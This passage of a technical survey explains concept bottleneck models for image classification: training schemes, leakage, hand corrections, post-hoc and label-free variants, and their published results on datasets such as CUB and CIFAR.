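| Independent | *L*₂(*g*(*x*), *c*) | *L*₁(*f*(*c*), *y*) |
| Sequential | *L*₂(*g*(*x*), *c*), trained first | *L*₁(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), with *g* fixed |
| Joint | *L*₁(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ · *L*₂(*g*(*x*), *c*) | the same sum, at the same time |

The schemes differ in what *f* can learn from a concept score. Suppose some birds have orange wings, which no concept describes. In independent training, *f* is trained only on the true labels, so "red wing" is always 0 or 1 and *f* can't learn what a score in between means. In sequential training, *f* is trained on the encoder's actual scores. If the encoder gives orange wings a 0.3 because they look slightly red, *f* can learn that 0.3 indicates an orange-winged species.

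In joint training, the class loss also changes the encoder. It can push the "red wing" score for orange wings towards 0.3 because that helps to identify the species, even if the score becomes less accurate. This extra class information in the scores is called leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) mentions independent training on yes-or-no concepts as a recommended remedy, though it somewhat reduces accuracy. The constant λ controls how strongly the concept labels constrain joint training. At λ = 0 the labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary classifier, while a very large λ approaches sequential training.

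### Correcting a score by hand

Suppose *f* computes the score for one species as 2 times "red wing" minus 1 times "curved beak". The encoder gives a photograph 0.2 for the wing and 0.9 for the beak, so the result is

2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.5

A birdwatcher sees that the wing is in fact red and sets its score to 1. The result becomes

2 × 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 1.1

If *f* converts this number into a probability with the function σ, the probability of the species rises from 38% to 75%. Neither part of the model needs retraining.

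Correcting a concept changes only the model's value for that concept. In an example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling may occur with arthritis without causing it. Reducing the swelling then wouldn't cure the patient, but correcting a wrong swelling score can still make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate.

In the sequential and joint bird models, *f* receives concept logits, which have no natural value for "present". Koh and colleagues therefore replace the logit of a present concept with the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits, and the logit of an absent concept with the 5th percentile.

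### Knee x-rays and birds

The first experiment used 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. The model predicted an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 through ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. Radiologists use these signs to assign the grade, so the concepts suit the task unusually well. In the second experiment, the model identified bird species in the CUB dataset. Because the crowd workers' labels were unreliable, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote, and kept only the 112 attributes then present in at least ten species.

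For knees, the table gives the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake, measured in grades. For birds, it gives the share of photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee grade error | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
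| Ordinary model | 0.441 | 17.5% | n/a |

On the knee task, the sequential and joint bottleneck models performed slightly better than the ordinary model. Koh and colleagues call the results on both tasks comparable, but that overstates how well the bottleneck models did on birds. The independent model made over a third more mistakes than the ordinary one, and joint training closed only part of the gap. A network with no bottleneck, which predicted concepts as a side task, had the lowest error on birds, 16.2%. But changing a concept score in that network doesn't change the predicted class, because the network doesn't use the concept scores to predict it.

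Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the bird concepts from the ordinary model by fitting linear classifiers to its activations, much as TCAV does. These classifiers were wrong 9.3% of the time, nearly three times as often as the bottlenecks. An analyst who already knows which concepts matter therefore has good reason to train a model on them, if the labels exist.

### How much the corrections helped

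Koh and colleagues simulated corrections with a program that replaced predicted concepts with their true labels and recalculated the class. For knee images, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The program corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. For bird images, it corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups at random. Accuracy improved substantially only after the program had corrected several groups.

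The independent models gained most from correction in both experiments, because their *f* had been trained on true concept labels and corrected values were the same kind of input. In the knee experiment, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two bottlenecks without corrections and better once all ten concepts were correct. A joint model with too small a λ got slightly worse after correction, because its scores did not match the concepts well. Corrections also became less useful when the three-layer *f* of the knee models was replaced with a linear one, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

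The simulated bird expert is unrealistically good because it never misjudges a concept and supplies values for the species as a whole. In effect, it looks up the species the model is trying to identify and reports, for example, that species' typical wing colour. Koh and colleagues left out parts of the bird that were not visible, but acknowledge that the results are still optimistic.

### Less data and different backgrounds

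On knees, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary model trained on all of it. There was no such saving on birds, where the joint model was only slightly better than the ordinary one when data were scarce. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a simple case in which every relationship is linear. With enough training data, they show that

excess error of independent CBM / excess error of ordinary model ≤ [ (*k*/*d*) · σ*ʏ*² + σ*ᴄ*² ] / [ σ*ʏ*² + σ*ᴄ*² ]

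where *k* is the number of concepts, *d* is the number of input values, and σ*ʏ*² and σ*ᴄ*² are the variances of the noise in the class and concept labels. Excess error is the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a class noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or a tenth. A bottleneck therefore saves the most data when there are few concepts and their labels are cleaner than the class labels.

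To test how the models handle changed backgrounds, Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so a robin might always appear against the sky. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary model was wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential one. A concept such as "black wing" occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to it. The CBMs' advantage depends on how the backgrounds were assigned. If all the black-winged birds had shared one background, the concept scores could have depended on it too.

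### A vector for each concept

The gap on birds suggests that one number per concept can carry too little information, and the problem gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. One remedy is a hybrid bottleneck, which adds unlabelled numbers alongside the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, found that correcting concepts in such a model had little effect on its accuracy, presumably because *f* could use the information in the unlabelled numbers instead.

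Their alternative, the concept embedding model (CEM), gives each concept a vector instead of a number. For every image and concept *i*, the network computes two vectors, *v*⁺ for "present" and *v*⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function takes both and estimates the probability *p* that the concept is present. The class model then receives the mixture

*vᵢ* = *p* · *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) · *v*⁻

If *v*⁺ is (2, 1), *v*⁻ is (0, −1) and *p* is 0.1, the mixture is (0.2, −0.8). If an expert sees that the concept is present and sets *p* to 1, the class model receives (2, 1) instead. In the experiments on photographs, each vector had 16 entries, so a CEM for CUB passes 1,792 numbers to *f*, while an ordinary CBM passes 112. During training, the method sets a random quarter of the probabilities to their true values to prepare the model for corrections by experts.

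Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared joint models on CUB and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In their CelebA task, eight yes-or-no attributes define 256 classes, but the models get labels for only six. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes. The table gives class accuracy.

| Dataset | No concepts | CBM | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73.4% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
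| CelebA | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

The CEM was at least as accurate as the alternatives on both, and it responded to corrections, while the hybrid barely did. Its advantage after correction is clearest on CelebA. On CUB, where the concept list is nearly complete, an independent CBM gained more than the CEM from correct interventions but lost accuracy faster when the simulated expert made mistakes.

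This tolerance of mistakes suggests that even the wrong vector carries information about the class. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds a lot of this leakage in CEMs and warns that good results after correction don't rule it out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that the leakage is harmless as long as corrections leave it intact.

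### When a correct correction makes things worse

Correcting only some of the concepts can lower accuracy even if every correction is right. For example, the birdwatcher's species has weights of 2 for "red wing" and −1 for "curved beak", and a bird of that species may have both features. If the encoder gives the wing 0.4 and the beak 0.2, the species' score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which favours the right species. Correcting only the beak to 1 changes the score to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which counts against it. Correcting the wing to 1 as well raises the score to 1. The two original errors had partly cancelled out, and correcting the beak removed only one of them.

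Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often this happens in hybrid bottlenecks. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. One existing remedy trains the model to do well when all its concepts are correct. With this remedy, full correction helped on average, but 91% of the orders still passed through a stage where the average loss was higher than before any correction. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training:

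max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

The share of harmful orders fell to 51%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The percentages of harmful orders exaggerate the problem because they count any increase in loss, however small. With the older remedy alone, the largest increase along an order averaged only 0.0054, and the penalty reduced that average to 0.0004. Harm was more common when the 50 concepts left out more of what distinguishes the species.

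### Corrections by people

Koh and colleagues hoped that a radiologist working with a CBM would do better than either alone, and said that showing this would take studies with people. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two such studies. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a CBM. Seven changed concept scores, 93 times in total, but only 14 of those changes altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. In the other study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model. Changing concepts made players agree with the model more often, without a significant gain in accuracy. Both studies were small, and participants had to set yes-or-no concepts with a sliding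 scale, which may have confused them.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 705 participants recruited online. In the first study, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items and received one of four kinds of support from an independently trained CBM with six concepts. The model was right about eight of the ten items, and participants got no feedback on their answers. The table shows how often participants were right.

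| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they didn't differ significantly from each other, so a plain prediction may have been enough. For sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, though neither was significantly better than the predicted class alone. The sparrow groups are also less comparable than they should be, because Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of that study's recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group without support.

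About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Without them, the interactive group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the group shown only the predicted class. The rise may partly reflect who chose to change concepts, since diligent people probably click more and also answer better. Bogani and colleagues consider that unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for emails. It did, however, raise the estimated odds ratio for a correct answer on emails, relative to no support, from 1.65 to 2.04.

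The difference between the two tasks fits Koh and colleagues' expectation that corrections would help most where people can recognise the concepts more easily than the class. Most people can see a striped chest without being able to tell sparrow species apart. It is harder to judge whether an email has an "operational tone", and participants who changed an email's concepts were no more accurate on those emails than on the rest.

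But people were much less thorough than the simulated expert. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. On the photographs that the model misclassified, participants who could change concepts were right 60% of the time, or 65% excluding those who never used the feature. The overall figures imply that people with no support got roughly 70% of these photographs right. The CBM therefore improved accuracy only on the photographs it classified correctly, from 74% without support to 89%.

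## How a post-hoc concept bottleneck converts a trained classifier

The post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) of Yuksekgonul and colleagues converts a trained classifier without requiring concept labels for every training image. It keeps every layer up to the last set of activations and replaces the final step, which turns those activations into logits, with two new steps. The first computes concept scores from the activations, and the second computes the class from the scores.

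### A bank of concept directions

The scores come from a concept bank, which holds one direction in activation space for each concept. One way to get a direction is from example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 50 images with each concept and 50 without it, and fitted a CAV as TCAV does. For everyday photographs, the bank held 170 concepts from Broden, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. For skin lesions, it held eight concepts from a separate dermatology dataset.

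The other way to get a concept's direction is to use CLIP's vector for the word. To choose the words, Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of relations between everyday things, which lists whiskers and sharp claws under "cat". This gave between 206 and 822 concepts per task. With this method, the activations must come from CLIP's own image encoder, because a CLIP word vector has no meaning in another network's activation space. CLIP is also less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

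### From an activation to a class

The score of a concept is the projection of the image's activation *a* onto the concept's direction *c*:

score = (*a* · *c*) / |*c*|²

For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (2, 0), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and the squared length of the direction is 4, so the score is 6/4, or 1.5. The activation's second entry doesn't affect the score because the direction's second entry is 0. If every other direction in the bank also has 0 there, the new classifier receives no information about the activation's second entry.

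A projection can also miss concepts that the network represents poorly. As with the bird concepts, Koh and colleagues recovered knee concepts less accurately from an ordinary network than from a trained bottleneck. The average correlation with the true values was 0.72 for the ordinary network and 0.84 for the bottleneck.

The last step is a linear classifier. If "striped" has a weight of 2 for the class "zebra", a score of 1.5 adds 3 to the zebra logit. Fitting minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the weights:

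(λ / *NK*) · [ α · Σ|*w*| + (1 − α) · Σ*w*² ]

Here *N* is the number of concepts, *K* is the number of classes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the first sum, which pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero and leaves fewer concepts to read for each class. The directions stay fixed during this step.

### A second route to the class

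If the bank lacks concepts that the task needs, the new classifier will be less accurate than the original. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid version, PCBM-h, which adds a second predictor, the residual *r*:

logits = *g*(concept scores) + *r*(*a*)

The method fits the concept classifier *g* first, freezes it, and then fits *r* on the full activation. This order is meant to make *r* supply only what the concepts miss.

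The formula doesn't guarantee this, because both parts are linear. In the example above, the concept part of the zebra logit puts a weight of 1 on the activation's first entry and 0 on the second. If the original classifier used weights of 1.5 and 4, a residual with weights of 0.5 and 4 would make the hybrid give the original logit for every image. A suitable residual exists for any concept bank, including a meaningless one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues penalise large residual weights, which discourages this outcome but doesn't rule it out. Matching the original model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that a PCBM-h's concepts are good.

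The hybrid also fails Knab and colleagues' definition of a bottleneck, which allows no information about the class to bypass the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, class it as a "sidechannel" model. They propose measuring the share of predictions that stay the same when the sidechannel's output no longer depends on the image. They did not test PCBM-h, but its published accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, is 68% with the residual and 52% without it. At least 16% of the predictions must therefore change, so the share that stays the same can't exceed 84%.

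Yuksekgonul and colleagues examined when the residual changes a prediction. On CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which has the same kind of photographs in ten classes, the residual changed predictions mostly where the concept classifier had low confidence, and they report that these changes corrected mistakes. They acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concept bank is inadequate.

As in other hybrid bottlenecks, correcting a concept by hand has less effect. If a user sees that the zebra's "stripes" are shadows and sets the score to zero, the logit loses 3, but the residual still adds 0.5 × 3 from the same activation. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that concept corrections in existing methods generally don't carry over to the residual. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids the residual and instead uses an ordinary, opaque model as a teacher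 for the concept classifier.

### Results on six datasets

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the three models on six tasks. The COCO-Stuff task was to detect 20 objects in everyday scenes, each of which usually appears alongside something else, such as wine glasses on dining tables. The HAM10000 and ISIC tasks were to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR and CUB. For COCO-Stuff it gives mean average precision, which is high when images with an object rank above images without it. For skin lesions it gives the probability that a malignant lesion gets a higher score than a benign one, so guessing would give 0.5.

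| Dataset | Source of concepts | Original | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | images | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-10 | words | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | images | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-100 | words | 0.701 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO-Stuff | images | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| COCO-Stuff | words | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.769 |
| CUB | images | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
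| HAM10000 | images | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | images | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The plain PCBM is comparable to the original model on COCO-Stuff, CUB and HAM10000, where the result is impressive for only eight concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call it comparable everywhere except on CIFAR-100, which is too generous for ISIC and for CIFAR-10, where the error rate doubled from 11% to 22%. Concepts from words did better than concepts from images on all three datasets where both were available, though the word banks were also larger.

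On CUB, an ordinary concept bottleneck trained on top of the same frozen network reached 62.9%, slightly better than the original classifier, but it used 112 concept labels for every training photograph. The PCBM's bank needed 100 labelled examples per concept, or 11,200 labels, enough to label 100 photographs with every concept. The ordinary bottleneck needed about 20 times as many labels to reach similar accuracy.

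### Accurate classes from meaningless concepts

Even a plain PCBM can be accurate without relying on the meaning of its concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, PCBMs with real concept banks were only marginally more accurate than those with random banks of the same size.

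For example, the activation (3, 1) has a score of 4/2 = 2 on the arbitrary direction (1, 1) and 2/2 = 1 on another, (1, −1). The sum of the scores is 3 and their difference is 1, which recovers the original activation, so a linear classifier on these two scores can do anything that one on the activation can. Real activations have hundreds of entries but tend to vary in far fewer independent ways, so a moderate number of random directions can preserve most of the information.

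Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested whether real concepts keep their meaning when the example images look different from the task images. They used synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew every concept. When the examples came from the task itself, the concept scores were 100% accurate. When the examples were abstract patterns, the scores were right for 98% of new patterns but only 77% of task images. The final classifier still identified every shape correctly because it had learned to use the distorted scores. When the researchers replaced it with the correct rule for assigning classes from concepts, accuracy fell to 21%.

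This matters for anyone who defines medical or wildlife concepts with Broden. The test used a deliberately large mismatch, so 21% is not a typical figure, but class accuracy did not reveal the problem. As a check that needs no concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to tell the example images from the task images by their activations. In their synthetic data, the more easily the two sets could be told apart, the more errors the concept scores contained, with a correlation above 0.9.

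### Whether the weights are importance scores

A PCBM's linear classifier provides two scores for how much a concept matters, so the 2024 review by Shams Khoozani and colleagues is wrong to list none. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) take a concept's weight for a class as its global importance, and the weight times the concept's score in one image as its local importance. For the zebra, these are 2 and 3. The local values add up to the logit, apart from a constant.

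However, a concept's weight also depends on the length of its direction vector. If the direction for "striped" were (4, 0) instead of (2, 0), the score would be 12/16 = 0.75, and the weight would have to double to 4 for the same effect. Comparing the weights of two concepts is therefore fair only if their scores vary by similar amounts. The local values don't have this problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that a weight may not reflect a concept's causal effect, and that in a PCBM-h the residual can add to a concept's influence or cancel it, so the net effect may differ from the weight.

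Aysel and colleagues checked a PCBM's explanations against the CUB labels. For each test photograph, they took the concept with the largest local importance. That concept was present in only 49% of the photographs, or 55% of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". Some of these cases may be legitimate. A negative weight times a negative score counts in favour of a class, so the absence of a white throat can be a reasonable clue, but a reader who sees only the concept's name would still be misled.

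They also made a heatmap for each concept and checked whether the most active twelfth of the picture contained the centre of the body part named in the concept. For the top concept, it did so 13% of the time, little better than the 8% expected from a random twelfth. The heatmap for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body. The scores therefore seem to depend more on the whole bird than on the named part.

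### Editing a class through its weights

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested global interventions on classifiers with a known flaw. In one of ten scenarios, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs of tables contained a cat. The obvious edit is to prune the concept "dog" by setting its weight for "table" to zero.

Pruning generally lowers the table logit, so they also tried scaling up the remaining positive weights to restore the original total. If the weights are 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "legs", pruning "dog" reduces the total from 6 to 3, and doubling the other two brings it back to 6. The results table shows average accuracy over the ten scenarios, with retraining on images like those in the test as an upper reference.

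| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| PCBM-h | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

The hybrid gained less, presumably because its residual still carried information about dogs. Most of the gain in both models came from rescaling, which makes the result harder to interpret. Accuracy here appears to cover only the affected class, since nearly all the figures for single scenarios are multiples of 1/50 and each class had 50 test images. Doubling the weights for "wood" and "legs" makes the model predict "table" more often, which would raise accuracy on tables even if the model also misclassified more beds as tables.

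In practice, nobody tells the user which concept is misleading. In a study of this situation, 30 volunteers with machine learning experience edited models in nine scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and chose which to prune, without seeing any accuracy figures. They removed 3.65 concepts on average and took 34 seconds per scenario. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9% for PCBM and from 64.2% to 73.6% for PCBM-h. Pruning the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy slightly. Choosing concepts one at a time for the largest gain on test images raised it to 74.0% for PCBM and 76.6% for PCBM-h.

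The paper also reports accuracy over all five classes for this study, which helps to settle the doubt about side effects. When every training photograph of a keyboard included a cat, volunteers raised the hybrid's accuracy on keyboards from 52% to 79%, and its overall accuracy from 76.4% to 81.1%. A 27-point gain on one class in five would raise overall accuracy by 5.4 points if the other classes stayed the same. The actual rise was 4.7 points, so the other classes lost very little accuracy.

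### An attempt to repeat the experiments

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) largely confirmed the original accuracy results and the finding that a PCBM can work without labelled concept images. They also tested PCBMs on sound recordings, using an audio model related to CLIP. On city sounds, the original model reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for a PCBM with concepts derived from words and 60.3% when the residual was added. On a second collection, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 28.0%, and the residual did not improve it. A residual that could in principle restore the original classifier may therefore fail to do so after training.

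The editing results did not replicate. When the misleading concept was known, accuracy was 86.37% before editing, 86.39% after pruning and 86.38% after pruning and rescaling. In a repeat of the user study, volunteers' edits lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly below the 74.1% from random pruning. Even choosing the best concept to prune at each step gave only 74.7%, so the poor result can't be due to the volunteers' judgement alone.

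The two teams may have measured different things. An unedited accuracy of 86% is far above the original 66%, and would make more sense as an average over all five classes than as the accuracy on the affected class. Averaging could hide a modest improvement in one class, but it wouldn't explain the nine-point loss in the user study. Differences in the setup are another possible cause, since Midavaine and colleagues report that some details and code were missing from the original release. Until someone resolves the conflict, a user who prunes a PCBM should check its accuracy on every class before and after the edit.

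## How bottlenecks are built without concept labels

A PCBM needs labelled example images unless it converts CLIP's own image encoder. Three later methods need no concept labels. They divide up two jobs that Knab and colleagues distinguish in their survey: choosing the concepts and their meanings, and detecting those concepts in images. The original CBM relied on people for both jobs.

### Label-free CBM: a list from a language model

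In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use the language model GPT-3 to choose the concepts. They ask it three questions about each class: which features matter most for recognising it, what people commonly see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the answers include "flippers" and "a diving tank".

GPT-3 generates concepts from the class name alone, without images, so the list needs filtering. For CIFAR-10, five filters reduced the list from 177 concepts to 142.

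| Reason for removal | Removed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | 3 | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" |
| Too similar to a class name | 10 | "a car", "truck driver" |
| Too similar to another concept | 10 | "4 wheels", because "four wheels" was on the list |
| Absent from the training images, according to CLIP | 7 | "passengers", "a mechanic" |
| Poorly matched by the finished concept layer | 5 | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" |

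The filters hardly affect accuracy, but they make the explanations more useful. Without them, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

CLIP then takes the place of human labellers. It computes how similar each training image is to the name of each concept. A new linear layer converts the classifier's activations into concept scores, and training adjusts this layer until its scores follow CLIP's similarities. For one concept, let *q* be the list of the layer's scores for all training images and *p* the list of CLIP's similarities, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

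similarity = (*q*³ · *p*³) / (|*q*³| |*p*³|)

where the cube applies to each entry. This is the cosine between the two cubed lists. Cubing gives the clearest examples the most influence, since an image three standard deviations above average counts as 27 and an image one standard deviation above average counts as 1. The last filter removes concepts whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45. CLIP only provides the targets, so the classifier itself can be any network.

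The final step fits a linear classifier to the concept scores, with the same kind of penalty as in a PCBM. Oikarinen and colleagues set its strength so that each class keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights. They were the first to build a CBM for all of ImageNet, which used about 4,500 concepts and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original ResNet-50. On CUB, their CBM was 74.3% accurate, compared with 76.7% for the original model. When they took the CUB concepts from ConceptNet, as PCBM does for other datasets, accuracy fell to 2%, because ConceptNet has nothing useful on names such as "Groove billed Ani".

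Because the weights are readable, people can also correct the model by hand. The ImageNet model had labelled a photograph of a hamper "shopping basket", so Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for "hamper" and lowered it for "shopping basket". Five such edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. These were edits that had worked well on those same images, so a typical edit would probably help less.

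Online raters looked at the ten images that scored highest for each concept in the ImageNet model. They agreed that the concept's name fitted in 76% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary units of the original network that CLIP-Dissect had named. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 generate the ImageNet concept list again, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, but the concepts and weights behind individual predictions could change considerably. Two almost equally accurate models could therefore explain the same photograph differently.

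Label-free CBM is close to the predefined end of the range. A language model chooses the concepts instead of a person, and the images can be used to remove concepts from the list but not to add them. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, object that such lists reflect the class names and can miss what the photographs show. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that some differences, such as the patterns of two similar snakes, are hard to put into words. For specialised data such as medical images, where concept labels exist and CLIP is weak, they recommend methods that use those labels.

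### Discover-then-name: directions first, words afterwards

A language model may list concepts that CLIP can't detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, avoid this by first finding out what CLIP represents and only then looking for names. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for CC3M, a large collection of web images. For an activation *a*, the autoencoder computes a list of concept strengths *c* and a reconstruction *â*:

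*c* = max(0, *W*ₑ*a*),  *â* = *W*ᴅ*c*

Each column of *W*ᴅ is a direction that stands for one concept. Training minimises

|*a* − *â*|² + λ · Σ*cᵢ*

The squared difference penalises poor reconstructions, and the sum penalises using many concepts or using them strongly. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can add 3 times (1, 0) and 4 times (0, 1), for a total strength of 7, or use 5 times (0.6, 0.8), for a total of 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty is lower for the single direction. The autoencoder has far more directions than the activation has entries, so it can use separate directions for many patterns.

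Rao and colleagues name each direction by comparing it with CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words and choosing the word with the highest cosine similarity. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the concept strengths. The autoencoder needs no class labels, and the same concepts can serve several tasks.

The names depend heavily on the word list. One direction for arched bridges and another for suspension bridges were both named "bridges". When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each direction got the right name. When they instead removed "bridges", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges of these kinds. Explanations of predictions contain similarly odd names, such as "everest" supporting "glacier" and "toaster" supporting "junkyard", the latter apparently because of the corroded metal. A user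 who reads only the names could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

In a user study, people found the autoencoder's concepts more consistent than CLIP's individual features. But when a direction was far from every word on the list, the images that activated it most often had no clear theme, so some directions may have no human meaning. Retraining the autoencoder can also produce different directions.

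Interventions worked well on the Waterbirds dataset. Its training photographs all show land birds on land or water birds on water, but its test photographs also include the opposite combinations. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck with five concepts per class and then deleted every concept that didn't describe a bird. Overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy on water birds on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Accuracy on the combinations seen in training fell by less than two points. When they deleted the bird concepts instead, overall accuracy fell to 60.8%, which confirms that those concepts contained much of the relevant information.

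This method discovers its concepts but takes their names from a predefined list. It also discovers them in general web images, so it may lack the fine distinctions needed for tasks such as identifying birds.

### DCBM: concepts cut from the training images

*DCBM*, short for data-efficient CBM (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024), derives concepts from 50 training images per class. It runs a segmentation or object detection model on the images and cuts out a rectangle around each region found. It then computes CLIP's activations for each crop and groups the crops with K-means, usually into 2,048 clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept. This resembles ACE, except that all classes share the clusters and the concepts are inputs to a new classifier rather than explanations of an existing one.

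The remaining steps are the same as in a PCBM, with the cluster centres as the concept directions. Names are optional, and Prasse and colleagues advise users to trust the crops more than the words. One concept for ice hockey was named "thirds", perhaps because a match has three periods. Users can also remove concepts by typing a word. If a user types "stone", DCBM can discard all centres close to CLIP's vector for that word before it trains the classifier.

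DCBM is the closest of the three to pure discovery, although the segmentation model sets the boundaries between concepts. Its concepts also suit the dataset. For CUB, they include birds' legs and birds perched upright on tree trunks.

A high concept score doesn't mean that the concept is visible in the image. For a correctly classified photograph of an ambulance, the second most important concept was a stethoscope, which wasn't in the picture. CLIP places ambulances and stethoscopes close together because both relate to medicine, so a projection can give a high score to a concept that is only related to what the image shows. Prasse and colleagues tested this more systematically by placing each test image in a two-by-two grid with three images from other classes and making heatmaps for the test image's five most important concepts. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, 65% of the heatmap fell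 on the correct image, compared with 25% by chance. On CUB, a dataset of birds, the figure was 34%. Different birds share many features, so some of the heat on the other images may be legitimate, but the result is still weak support for explanations of individual birds.

The table compares the three methods on the same large CLIP encoder, using figures that Prasse and colleagues compiled partly from earlier papers.

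| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CUB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier without concepts | 83.9% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Label-free CBM | n/a | 49.4% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Discover-then-name | 83.6% | 55.6% | n/a | 86.0% |
| DCBM (crops from Mask R-CNN) | 77.8% | 52.1% | 82.4% | 85.6% |

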